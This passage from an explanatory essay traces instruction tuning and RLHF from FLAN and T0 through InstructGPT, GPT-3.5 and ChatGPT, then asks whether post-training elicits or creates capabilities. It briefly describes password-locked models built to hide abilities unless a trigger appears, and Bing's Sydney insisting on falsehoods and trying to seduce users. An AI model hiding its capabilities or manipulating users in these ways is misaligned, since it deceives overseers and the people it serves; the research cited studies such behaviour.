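Google's and OpenAI's results probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different things. Wei and colleagues scored correct answers on types of task the model had never been trained on, while OpenAI's labellers judged responses to the kinds of request InstructGPT had been trained on. On benchmarks, the small InstructGPT's scores were flat or lower, which is fairly similar to what Google found.

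The difference in measures doesn't explain T0's results. Webson and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out tasks, much as Google did, and found gains even in a version with 3 billion parameters. They called the conflict with FLAN surprising and suggested it might be because T5 was pretrained to fill in gaps in text and because their prompts were more varied.

There is some support for the first. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, pretrained six models of at least 5 billion parameters in different ways. The GPT-style model did best straight after pretraining, but the order reversed after tuning on T0's tasks, and models pretrained by filling in gaps did better. So a T5-style model may well benefit more from instruction tuning than a GPT-style model of similar size. But the experiment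 only ranks designs against each other, and the GPT-style model could come last after tuning even if tuning didn't make it worse. The experiment also can't help explain InstructGPT, which is a GPT-style model.

The evidence on prompt variety is more direct. Adding templates made little difference to FLAN, but T0 improved when it was trained on more prompts per dataset.

Google's suggestion that the training tasks use up a small model's capacity has not held up well. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks, and only the smallest stopped improving on held-out questions before the full set. The next size up, with about 250 million parameters, was still improving, which should not happen if 40 tasks can use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion. The T5 results might not apply to GPT-style models, but Wei and Tay report that more tasks also helped the PaLM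 family, which is GPT-style and whose smallest member has 8 billion parameters. The harm to small models therefore looks more like a result of the 2021 recipe than a general rule.

### Academic tasks against customers' requests

To test the rival datasets, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and did the same with T0's data. From each run they kept the version that their reward model scored highest, which should have helped both models in the labellers' ratings. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, give or take 4 points in each case.

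The FLAN and T0 models, trained on a million academic examples, did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

The 78% figure reflects two differences, since InstructGPT was trained on other data and also with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's supervised model differs only in the data, and against it the FLAN version had a win rate of 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as "slightly worse", which seems an understatement. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts without RLHF, yet it beat models trained on more than seventy times as many academic examples by a wide margin.

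Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. They also thought that public datasets had too little variety in the kinds of inputs real users would supply.

The FLAN and T0 teams both cut off every training response at 256 tokens, or about 200 words. In the main T0 evaluation, the researchers listed the possible answers, calculated the probability T0 assigned to each, and counted the most probable as its choice. The model didn't have to write anything, so a model could get full marks without being able to write a decent paragraph.

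OpenAI was judging its own work, but an outside group later found the same split with different models. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on twelve instruction datasets, three of which appear in the table. Flan V2 is a sample of 100,000 examples from the 2022 collection. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant from scratch, and ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users shared. GSM is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of open-ended requests on which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's response to that of an OpenAI model from 2022.

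| Training data | MMLU | GSM | Open-ended win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | not tested |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score of all the datasets and the worst win rate. Open Assistant added just one point on MMLU but won most of the open-ended comparisons. Response length explains part of this difference. Responses in ShareGPT are on average more than eleven times as long as those in Flan V2, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences closely followed the number of different tokens in a response. The gap would have been smaller with a judge that favored long answers less. Still, someone who asks for help with a cover letter has good reason to be dissatisfied with a one-line response.

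### Was the work overlooked?

The people building language models did read the FLAN and T0 papers, so the papers were not overlooked in that sense. OpenAI had retrained its largest model on both datasets by March 2022. Longpre and colleagues list fourteen public instruction-tuning collections released between May 2020 and December 2022, most of them after FLAN.

OpenAI put its first instruction-following model on the API in January 2021, eight months before the FLAN paper, though people who make this claim also tend to assume that OpenAI picked up the idea from Google. In *The Flan Collection*, a Google blog post with the same title as the paper, Longpre and Roberts (2023) credit FLAN with introducing instruction tuning and list InstructGPT among the works that extended it. But Bosma and Wei, who helped create FLAN, wrote that it was not the first model to train on instructions, and claimed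 only that it was the first, to their knowledge, to do so at scale.

More plausibly, Google understood the work but failed to turn it into a product. Besides FLAN, it had LaMDA, a version of the same base model fine-tuned for dialogue, but it had not made either into a generally available chatbot by the time ChatGPT came out. Wei and colleagues mention one practical obstacle, the cost of serving a model with 137 billion parameters. Google released the smaller Flan-T5 models for anyone to download, but not FLAN or Flan-PaLM.

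Why Google made these choices is much less clear. Yi Tay, who contributed to Flan and left Google in 2023, discussed the period in *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He recalled that the big laboratories were already moving from specialised models to general ones, and that they worked "three years ahead of everybody else" while academics were still looking for small gains on single tasks. He saw ChatGPT as the final trigger for a change that was already coming. His account is evidence against neglect inside the laboratories, but it is one researcher's memory, and he does not discuss why Google did or did not release a product. He also overgeneralises about academics, since many university researchers worked on T0.

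The best-supported explanation is that FLAN and T0 were aimed at tasks few members of the public cared about. The Flan Collection's first author, Shayne Longpre, said much the same in a February 2023 Twitter thread. Longpre (2023) estimated that over 95% of the material in public collections was academic, short-answer and traditional, and called this a limitation. He thought OpenAI's advantage came partly from the creative and difficult requests people typed into its Playground, and he doubted that human feedback deserved as much credit as it usually got. He acknowledged that he was working from the InstructGPT paper because OpenAI had not documented ChatGPT.

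Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could generalise to new types of task, so a test with clear right answers was a sensible choice. Calling the tasks wrong is a judgement made with ChatGPT in mind. The choice did have a drawback, though. T0 beat GPT-3 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but it had never practised writing anything longer than about 200 words. Anyone could download it for free from October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT.

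## How much of ChatGPT's success came from post-training

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it differed from the original 2020 GPT-3 in its post-training, its better base model, and its free public access through a chat page. People who credit post-training with ChatGPT's success often compare the two, but that comparison mixes the effects of all three changes. Comparing the several other models OpenAI sold to developers between 2020 and 2022 separates some of these effects.

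### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

ChatGPT's base model belongs to the GPT-3.5 series. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the series to code-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022 for writing computer code. Its training data combined ordinary text with billions of lines of public source code. According to OpenAI's documentation, the data ran to June 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out, and the model could handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, roughly twice as many as GPT-3. The higher limit helps a chatbot, which has to process the conversation so far each time it replies. OpenAI did not explain how else the two generations differed.

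Few customers knew that the base model had changed. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by fine-tuning GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002, but the names make the change look minor. The name GPT-3.5 became public only when OpenAI posted an index of its models for researchers in late 2022. Before then, someone who noticed text-davinci-002 was better could easily have credited fine-tuning with an improvement that came from pretraining.

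According to the index, OpenAI used FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and RLHF for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 shows roughly what a better base model added, since the post-training method stayed the same, and comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 shows roughly what RLHF added. Both comparisons are imperfect because OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, and it warned in its model index that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data.

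### What RLHF changed

Ye and colleagues tested these models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks. Apart from the original GPT-3, text-davinci-001 was the weakest model on most tasks, which suggests the new base model helped. The step to RLHF made much less difference. On most tasks, text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002, but it did worse on sentiment classification and semantic matching (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). When the prompt contained no examples, though, text-davinci-003 was the best of all the models at semantic matching.

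The table gives accuracy on one of the datasets, where a model reads laptop reviews and judges what each reviewer thought of a particular feature. The model gpt-3.5-turbo is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to developers in March 2023.

| Model | Base model | Post-training | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | SFT | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | none | 92.9% | 97.0% |
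| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | SFT | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, for chat | 85.6% | 90.8% |

The model with no post-training did best here. This dataset makes it look stronger than the full results do, because a post-trained model came first on at least five of the nine tasks when prompts had no examples. Ye and colleagues also ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and the full datasets for the two newest models. Still, these figures are weak evidence that RLHF made GPT-3.5 much better at understanding text.

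Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes responses more human-like but does little for performance. They measured only performance, so the claim about human-like responses is an assumption. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* comes closer to testing that claim. Scale had an interest in the result because it supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, but it published a test on which the new model scored lower. Both models were given four worked examples and classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%, a difference of eleven reviews that may well be chance.

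When Scale removed the examples from its prompts, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as the older model had been with examples. RLHF seems to have made the examples unnecessary. Ye and colleagues found no such general advantage, probably because they collected many prompts for each dataset and kept the three that worked best, which few ordinary users would have done.

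The newer model was also better at writing to a specification. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 stopped rhyming after one verse, while text-davinci-003 wrote in couplets to the end. The newer model also followed requests for iambic pentameter more closely, though not perfectly.

text-davinci-003's outputs were also about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's on the same prompts, and when Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words to the older model's 23. In an example from The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a user asks which backend frameworks could run a web application, with the pros and cons of each. text-davinci-002 named three frameworks and added only that each had pros and cons. text-davinci-003 produced a numbered list with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The longer answer is better here because the shorter one leaves out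 half of what the user asked for. In other cases, the extra length may have been padding that raters happened to like. OpenAI acknowledged at ChatGPT's launch that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, similarly wrote on the day text-davinci-003 came out that it "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable", according to The Decoder.

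### What ChatGPT's makers said

For the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot, three months after its release. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models. He thought it was more accessible and usable, and better at inferring what a user wanted. Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Ye and colleagues' results support Schulman's claim about raw abilities, since gpt-3.5-turbo performed about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and somewhat worse on three.

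These statements compare ChatGPT with OpenAI's other models from 2022. Readers could easily mistake them for claims that ChatGPT was no more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020. Heaven's article adds to the confusion by describing the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5, although Ouyang and colleagues had built theirs on GPT-3.

Liam Fedus, another of the researchers, said the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process a little, and that the conversational data had a big positive effect. OpenAI used this data in both stages of post-training. For SFT, trainers wrote conversations with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. For the reward model, OpenAI picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them.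 Fedus's remark is good evidence that post-training on dialogue mattered, but we can't tell from it whether the demonstrations or the rankings helped more.

Schulman explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 why dialogue might help so much. The instruction-following models' task was roughly to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he called poorly defined and confusing for both the model and the labellers. Chat responses were easier to judge because people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. He thought this gave the model a more coherent personality and more sensible behaviour, including a better sense of its own limits. Leike told Heaven that labellers had favoured responses beginning "As a language model trained by OpenAI", a phrase nobody had deliberately put in.

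When Heaven asked about the chatbot's popularity, Leike said the team did not understand what was driving it. People who build a product can know how it works without knowing why it spreads, so the team's praise for the conversational data is better evidence that the data improved the responses than that it attracted users.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, but the interface, the price and the timing limit how much of that number we can credit to training. OpenAI released a model trained on dialogue, a page for chatting with it and free access on the same day. A similar model without the free chat page, text-davinci-003, had come out only two days earlier, so there was no time to see how popular it would have become by itself.

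### Habryka and Christiano on RLHF

In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led early research on RLHF and worked on it at OpenAI, published an essay about the effects of that research, including the worry that it had sped up commercial AI. Christiano thought this effect was small because RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, and imitation learning (supervised training on good examples) worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which he thought was worth some $10 billion in AI investment.

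Habryka's first premise was that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, and that the earlier InstructGPT training also came between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The model index shows that Christiano was right. Another participant pointed out that the relevant step was from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

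Habryka also argued that RLHF had been scarce, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline since GPT-3 came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good whether or not safety researchers had promoted it. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman had safety motives too. Whether RLHF would have arrived anyway matters for judging Christiano's career, but not for estimating how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

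Christiano and Habryka came closest to addressing this question when they discussed what OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and said the head-to-head comparisons he had seen between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 showed real but modest differences. Habryka expected good supervised data to be much harder to produce. He also thought it would give developers less control over details such as stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations give developers finer control than ratings do, though training on them works less well. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

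Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users as an assistant, made it easy for many people to try, and released it when the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. The first of these reasons is post-training. So he mainly doubted that the reinforcement learning was essential, although people sometimes cite him as a sceptic about post-training's role.

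Some participants in the discussion thought the convenient, free interface explained most of the excitement. But one had tried several times to get interesting dialogue from text-davinci-002, including in small Turing tests, and found the results unimpressive. On the day ChatGPT came out, he quickly felt that it was much better at conversation. This is one person's impression, and he admitted that he might have prompted the older model badly, but it suggests that someone who already had access to that model could still notice a difference.

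Schulman's 2024 interview partly supports each side. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, someone could have made something "decently close", but probably not with a single round of training on human-written text. He said that even excellent human text is hard for a model to fit because the model may not be capable of writing it. Without reinforcement learning, he would have had people edit the model's own outputs, trained the model on the edited text, and repeated the process several times. He thought this could have come "pretty close", though it would not have been trivial.

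This favours Christiano on whether RLHF was strictly necessary, but Habryka on how difficult the alternative would have been. Schulman said that such a procedure looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. The two methods are more alike than they sounded in the argument. FeedME, the "supervised" method behind text-davinci-002, already relied on labellers to rate the model's responses, and kept only those with the top rating.

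Schulman also mentioned an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning that OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT, presumably text-davinci-003. He said it would have been decently close to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper. It was good at writing and poetry but weaker on facts and knowing its limitations. If he is right, most of what people liked about ChatGPT's responses was already in a model that OpenAI hadn't built for chat.

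### Bing Chat and the missing experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney. Fortune (2023) describes messages in which it insisted that false information was correct and tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side. He believed that Microsoft had used a more powerful base model than ChatGPT's and had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. He thought the result was not commercially viable and concluded that RLHF had made the difference.

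The part about the base model is true. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, which according to Schulman had finished training the previous August. The part about the lack of RLHF was a hypothesis from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. He reasoned that Microsoft had too little time after ChatGPT's release to set up anything as complicated as RLHF, and that OpenAI might not have shared its own feedback data. He also noted that a Microsoft manager had described the chatbot's development in some detail, mentioning fine-tuning and classifiers but never reinforcement learning, and that Sydney repeated itself much as base models do.

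Branwen later wrote that the hypothesis had been confirmed, but Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show which kind of training was missing. OpenAI told Heaven that the model incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, but that is too vague to test the hypothesis. On 1 March Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that the chatbot's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so Microsoft was using some RLHF models by then, but he did not say whether it had been using any in February.

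Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, discussed several other explanations in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had suggested that Microsoft might have left out a filter because it would annoy people using a search engine, or switched one off to learn what could go wrong. Marcus added that Microsoft might have tried to put an existing RLHF layer on a newer model and found that it did not work. In that case, Sydney would be an example of RLHF failing.

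Even if Branwen was right about the training, Bing Chat differed from ChatGPT in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Microsoft inserted live search results into the prompts, which soon included articles and posts about Sydney's own behaviour. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model mixed up who had said what and started predicting the user's next message. As a quick fix, Microsoft capped the length of conversations.

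Sydney also may not represent the best that supervised training could do. One participant in the discussion with Habryka pointed out that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA repeated itself the way Sydney did, even though neither had been through RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was somewhat sceptical.

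Branwen made a better argument for Habryka's side, one that doesn't depend on how Microsoft trained Sydney. The small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was measured on ordinary tasks with fixed datasets. A company releasing a chatbot also has to worry about the worst thing it will write when thousands of people try to provoke it, and two models with the same accuracy could differ greatly there. ChatGPT had faced such users since December, with much less embarrassing results than Sydney's. If RLHF was responsible, benchmarks understate its value to a company deciding whether a chatbot is fit to release.

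Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, the chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. The public never saw this tested, because Bing was already using RLHF models by 1 March.

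## What it means for a capability to be latent in a base model

Whatever the public liked about ChatGPT, the elicitation claim is only about the model. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who wrote OpenAI's January 2022 statement, offered "unlocking" as one way of thinking about what post-training had done to GPT-3. Written out in full, their argument is roughly this:

1. After post-training, GPT-3 did things it had not done reliably before.
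2. The post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.
3. Training on that scale can't teach a model much that is new.
4. So GPT-3 could already do most of these things.

Lowe and Leike state the third step in relative terms, writing that their training could teach little compared with what the model learns in pretraining. That is hard to dispute, since GPT-3 didn't learn French from about 13,000 mostly English demonstrations. But the conclusion is about the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and a model could learn a particular new ability in the last 2% of training even if nearly everything else it knows came from pretraining.

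### How much a little training can teach

RLHF for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. For a fixed amount of text, pretraining compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 60 petaflop/s-days would be enough to pretrain a model of nearly 3 billion parameters from scratch. Such a model would learn grammar, facts and a good deal else. InstructGPT probably learned far less than that during RLHF, because much of the compute went into generating and scoring responses. But the compute figure alone doesn't rule out that it learned something important.

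Counting examples can mislead too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), again including Leike, explain why with a simple model in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Suppose a learner is choosing between 1,024 equally likely rules for answering questions. Its uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, or 10 bits. Seeing an example that only one of the rules predicts reduces that uncertainty to zero, even if the example's answer is just "yes". A single example can therefore change how the learner answers every later question.

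This is a counterexample to the third step, but it weakens OpenAI's conclusion less than one might expect. The example was so effective because the right rule was already on the learner's list. Donoway and colleagues interpret it the same way. A pretrained model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

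Teaching usually takes longer. In another of their toy models, the learner has to see each of a task's many separate concepts at least once before it can do the task. With 50 concepts appearing at random, this takes about 225 examples on average.

To tell the two cases apart, the paper proposes measuring how much general information a model absorbs in training. The measure is called excess description length, or EDL:

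$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th training answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. A surprising answer needs more bits. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits the finished model needs for answers it has not seen. Suppose the first 10 of 100 training answers take 3 bits each, the other 90 take half a bit each, and the finished model averages half a bit per new answer. The EDL is then 75 − 50, or 25 bits. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because nothing the model can learn from them helps with new examples.

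*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies this measure to real models and reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. So the third step seems right if we state it in bits absorbed instead of compute. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures how many bits InstructGPT absorbed.

Another way to limit what training can teach is to let it change very few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A new skill seems unlikely to fit in so little information, so this result is much better evidence for elicitation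 than a small compute budget is.

### Four tests of whether an ability is already there

A latent capability is something a model doesn't do reliably by default but can be made to do with little or no new training. Elicitation means getting the model to do it reliably. These definitions don't specify what counts as "made to do", and researchers have used at least four tests, which can give different results for the same model.

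One test for a latent capability is whether a better prompt produces it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most machine learning researchers already think roughly this way, and count a model as able to do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a success is fairly strong evidence that the base model already had the ability. But a prompt can also supply the answer. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gets the sum right without doing the addition. Harding and Sharadin would catch this by checking that the answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when the question is reworded.

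A failed prompt is much weaker evidence, because someone else may find a better one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

Researchers can also draw many responses to the same prompt and check whether any is correct. If a model gives a correct response with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. GPT-3 answered the InstructGPT paper's question about computer code half the time, so two samples would include at least one answer 75% of the time.

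A sampled answer can be correct by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a correct answer to any question, but it would be odd to say that it can do mathematics. Luck also matters in less extreme cases. Someone guessing at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Sampling is therefore most informative when a guess is very unlikely to succeed, or when someone checks the working as well as the answer.

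Finding no successes isn't conclusive either. If none of 128 samples is correct, we can be about 95% confident only that the model's success rate is below 2.3%.

The next test is whether a few training examples bring the ability out. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, such a model fails at the task, but training it on a few good demonstrations often restores the ability completely. The researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so it was clearly present before the demonstrations.

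In the experiments in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" over them. A few further training steps on a relevant task could bring a hidden ability back.

These experiments show that a hidden ability can return quickly, but a quick gain may have another cause, and nobody had deliberately hidden anything in GPT-3. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may learn the format of an answer, such as starting with "The answer is", much faster than it learns to get the answer right. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that a model that has merely learned the format doesn't appear to have gained an ability.

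Some researchers wouldn't accept a test that involves training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, which implies that a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model. This convention is sensible for deciding what a given model can do, but less helpful for deciding where an ability came from, because changing ten parameters makes a new model just as changing all of them does.

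Under the loosest test, an ability is latent if the model has all its parts, even if it never combines them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four made-up algebra systems. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and the model has to add moves forwards and backwards along a line. They used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations.

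If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 70%, it gets all five right 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, of the time, so a moderate improvement on each step makes it about 70 times more likely to get all five right.

Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked at the problems a model had never solved in 128 attempts before training. After training, the model solved 22.6% of these in at least one of every eight attempts, their standard for solvable, and its average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%.

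The ability to solve these problems was absent before training according to the sampling test, so Wang and colleagues call it a new capability. It was latent according to the parts test, since the models could already do single steps some of the time. The two sides can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether to call the ability new or latent.

The sampling result also depends on stopping at 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Most of the models had also already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment is weaker evidence about base models than the debate around it might suggest.

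A more basic weakness of the parts test is that nearly any capability counts as latent under it. GPT-3 could produce every word and symbol in a proof of any theorem, but that doesn't mean it could prove every theorem. The test is useful only if someone specifies which parts count and shows that combining them is the easy step.

### What training towards a reward does to probabilities

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, we can work out what happens to the probability of each response. Take a single prompt $x$. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be its probability after training, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

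$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The new probabilities must add up to 1. To find the maximum under that condition, we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero:

$$R(x,y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+1\right]-\lambda=0$$

Solving for the new probability gives:

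$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for every response and makes the probabilities sum to 1, so a response's new probability is proportional to its old one times $e^{R/\beta}$. If the old probability was exactly zero, the new one is also zero, whatever the reward.

Suppose one response earns $5\beta$ more reward than all the others. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, training multiplies its weight by 148.4 relative to the rest. If the model originally gave this response 2% of the time, its weight becomes 0.02 × 148.4, or 2.97, against 0.98 for everything else. Its new probability is 2.97 / 3.95, or 75%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

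| Probability before training | Probability after training | Chance of appearing in 100 samples before training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The 2% response would probably appear in 100 samples from the original model, but someone who compared only one response from before training with one from after could easily think it was a new ability. The same multiplication by 148 leaves the one-in-a-billion response too rare for anyone to notice.

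The formula describes the result of maximising the objective perfectly, and real training may stop well short of that. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an advantage of $5\beta$ is only 0.1 on the reward model's scale, which corresponds to labellers preferring the response about 52.5% of the time. In theory, an advantage of about 0.41 would be enough to raise a one-in-a-billion response to a probability of 50%.

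In practice, the model has to produce a response before the reward model can score it. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes. A type of response with a 2% chance on every prompt would appear about 5,000 times, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would most likely never appear. With a penalty this weak, training probably fails to reinforce very rare responses mainly because it never samples them.

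The formula also leaves out the pretraining mix that OpenAI added to InstructGPT's objective. InstructGPT's starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the calculation doesn't cover whatever that stage changed. Wang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their training objective.

### Li and Liu on elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this formula to build a general account of what post-training does. They ask whether a response belongs to the model's "accessible support", meaning the behaviours the model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and training. Asking only whether the response is possible would not be much use, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every sequence of tokens. Li and Liu call post-training elicitation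 when it makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable, and creation when it brings new behaviours into it.

They distinguish four situations, or regimes:

- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the base model already produces the behaviour fairly often, and the training data contain plenty of examples of it. Much instruction following, formatting and style belongs here.
- Tail reweighting: the behaviour is rare in a single sample but appears among many, like the 2% response in the table. Training can produce a large jump in benchmark scores without creating anything.
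- Barrier-crossing discovery: success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and ordinary sampling keeps losing the thread. Training needs help from something like search, rewards for good intermediate steps, or tools.
- Unsupported: the base model gives the behaviour no probability. Demonstrations that lack it give the model nothing to imitate, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, so new information has to come from somewhere else.

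Researchers often associate supervised fine-tuning with imitation and reinforcement learning with discovery. Li and Liu argue that this division doesn't match the one between eliciting capabilities and creating them. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples, but if those examples come from a stronger model or a long search, the model can learn things it would never have produced alone. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only make the model's existing responses more common.

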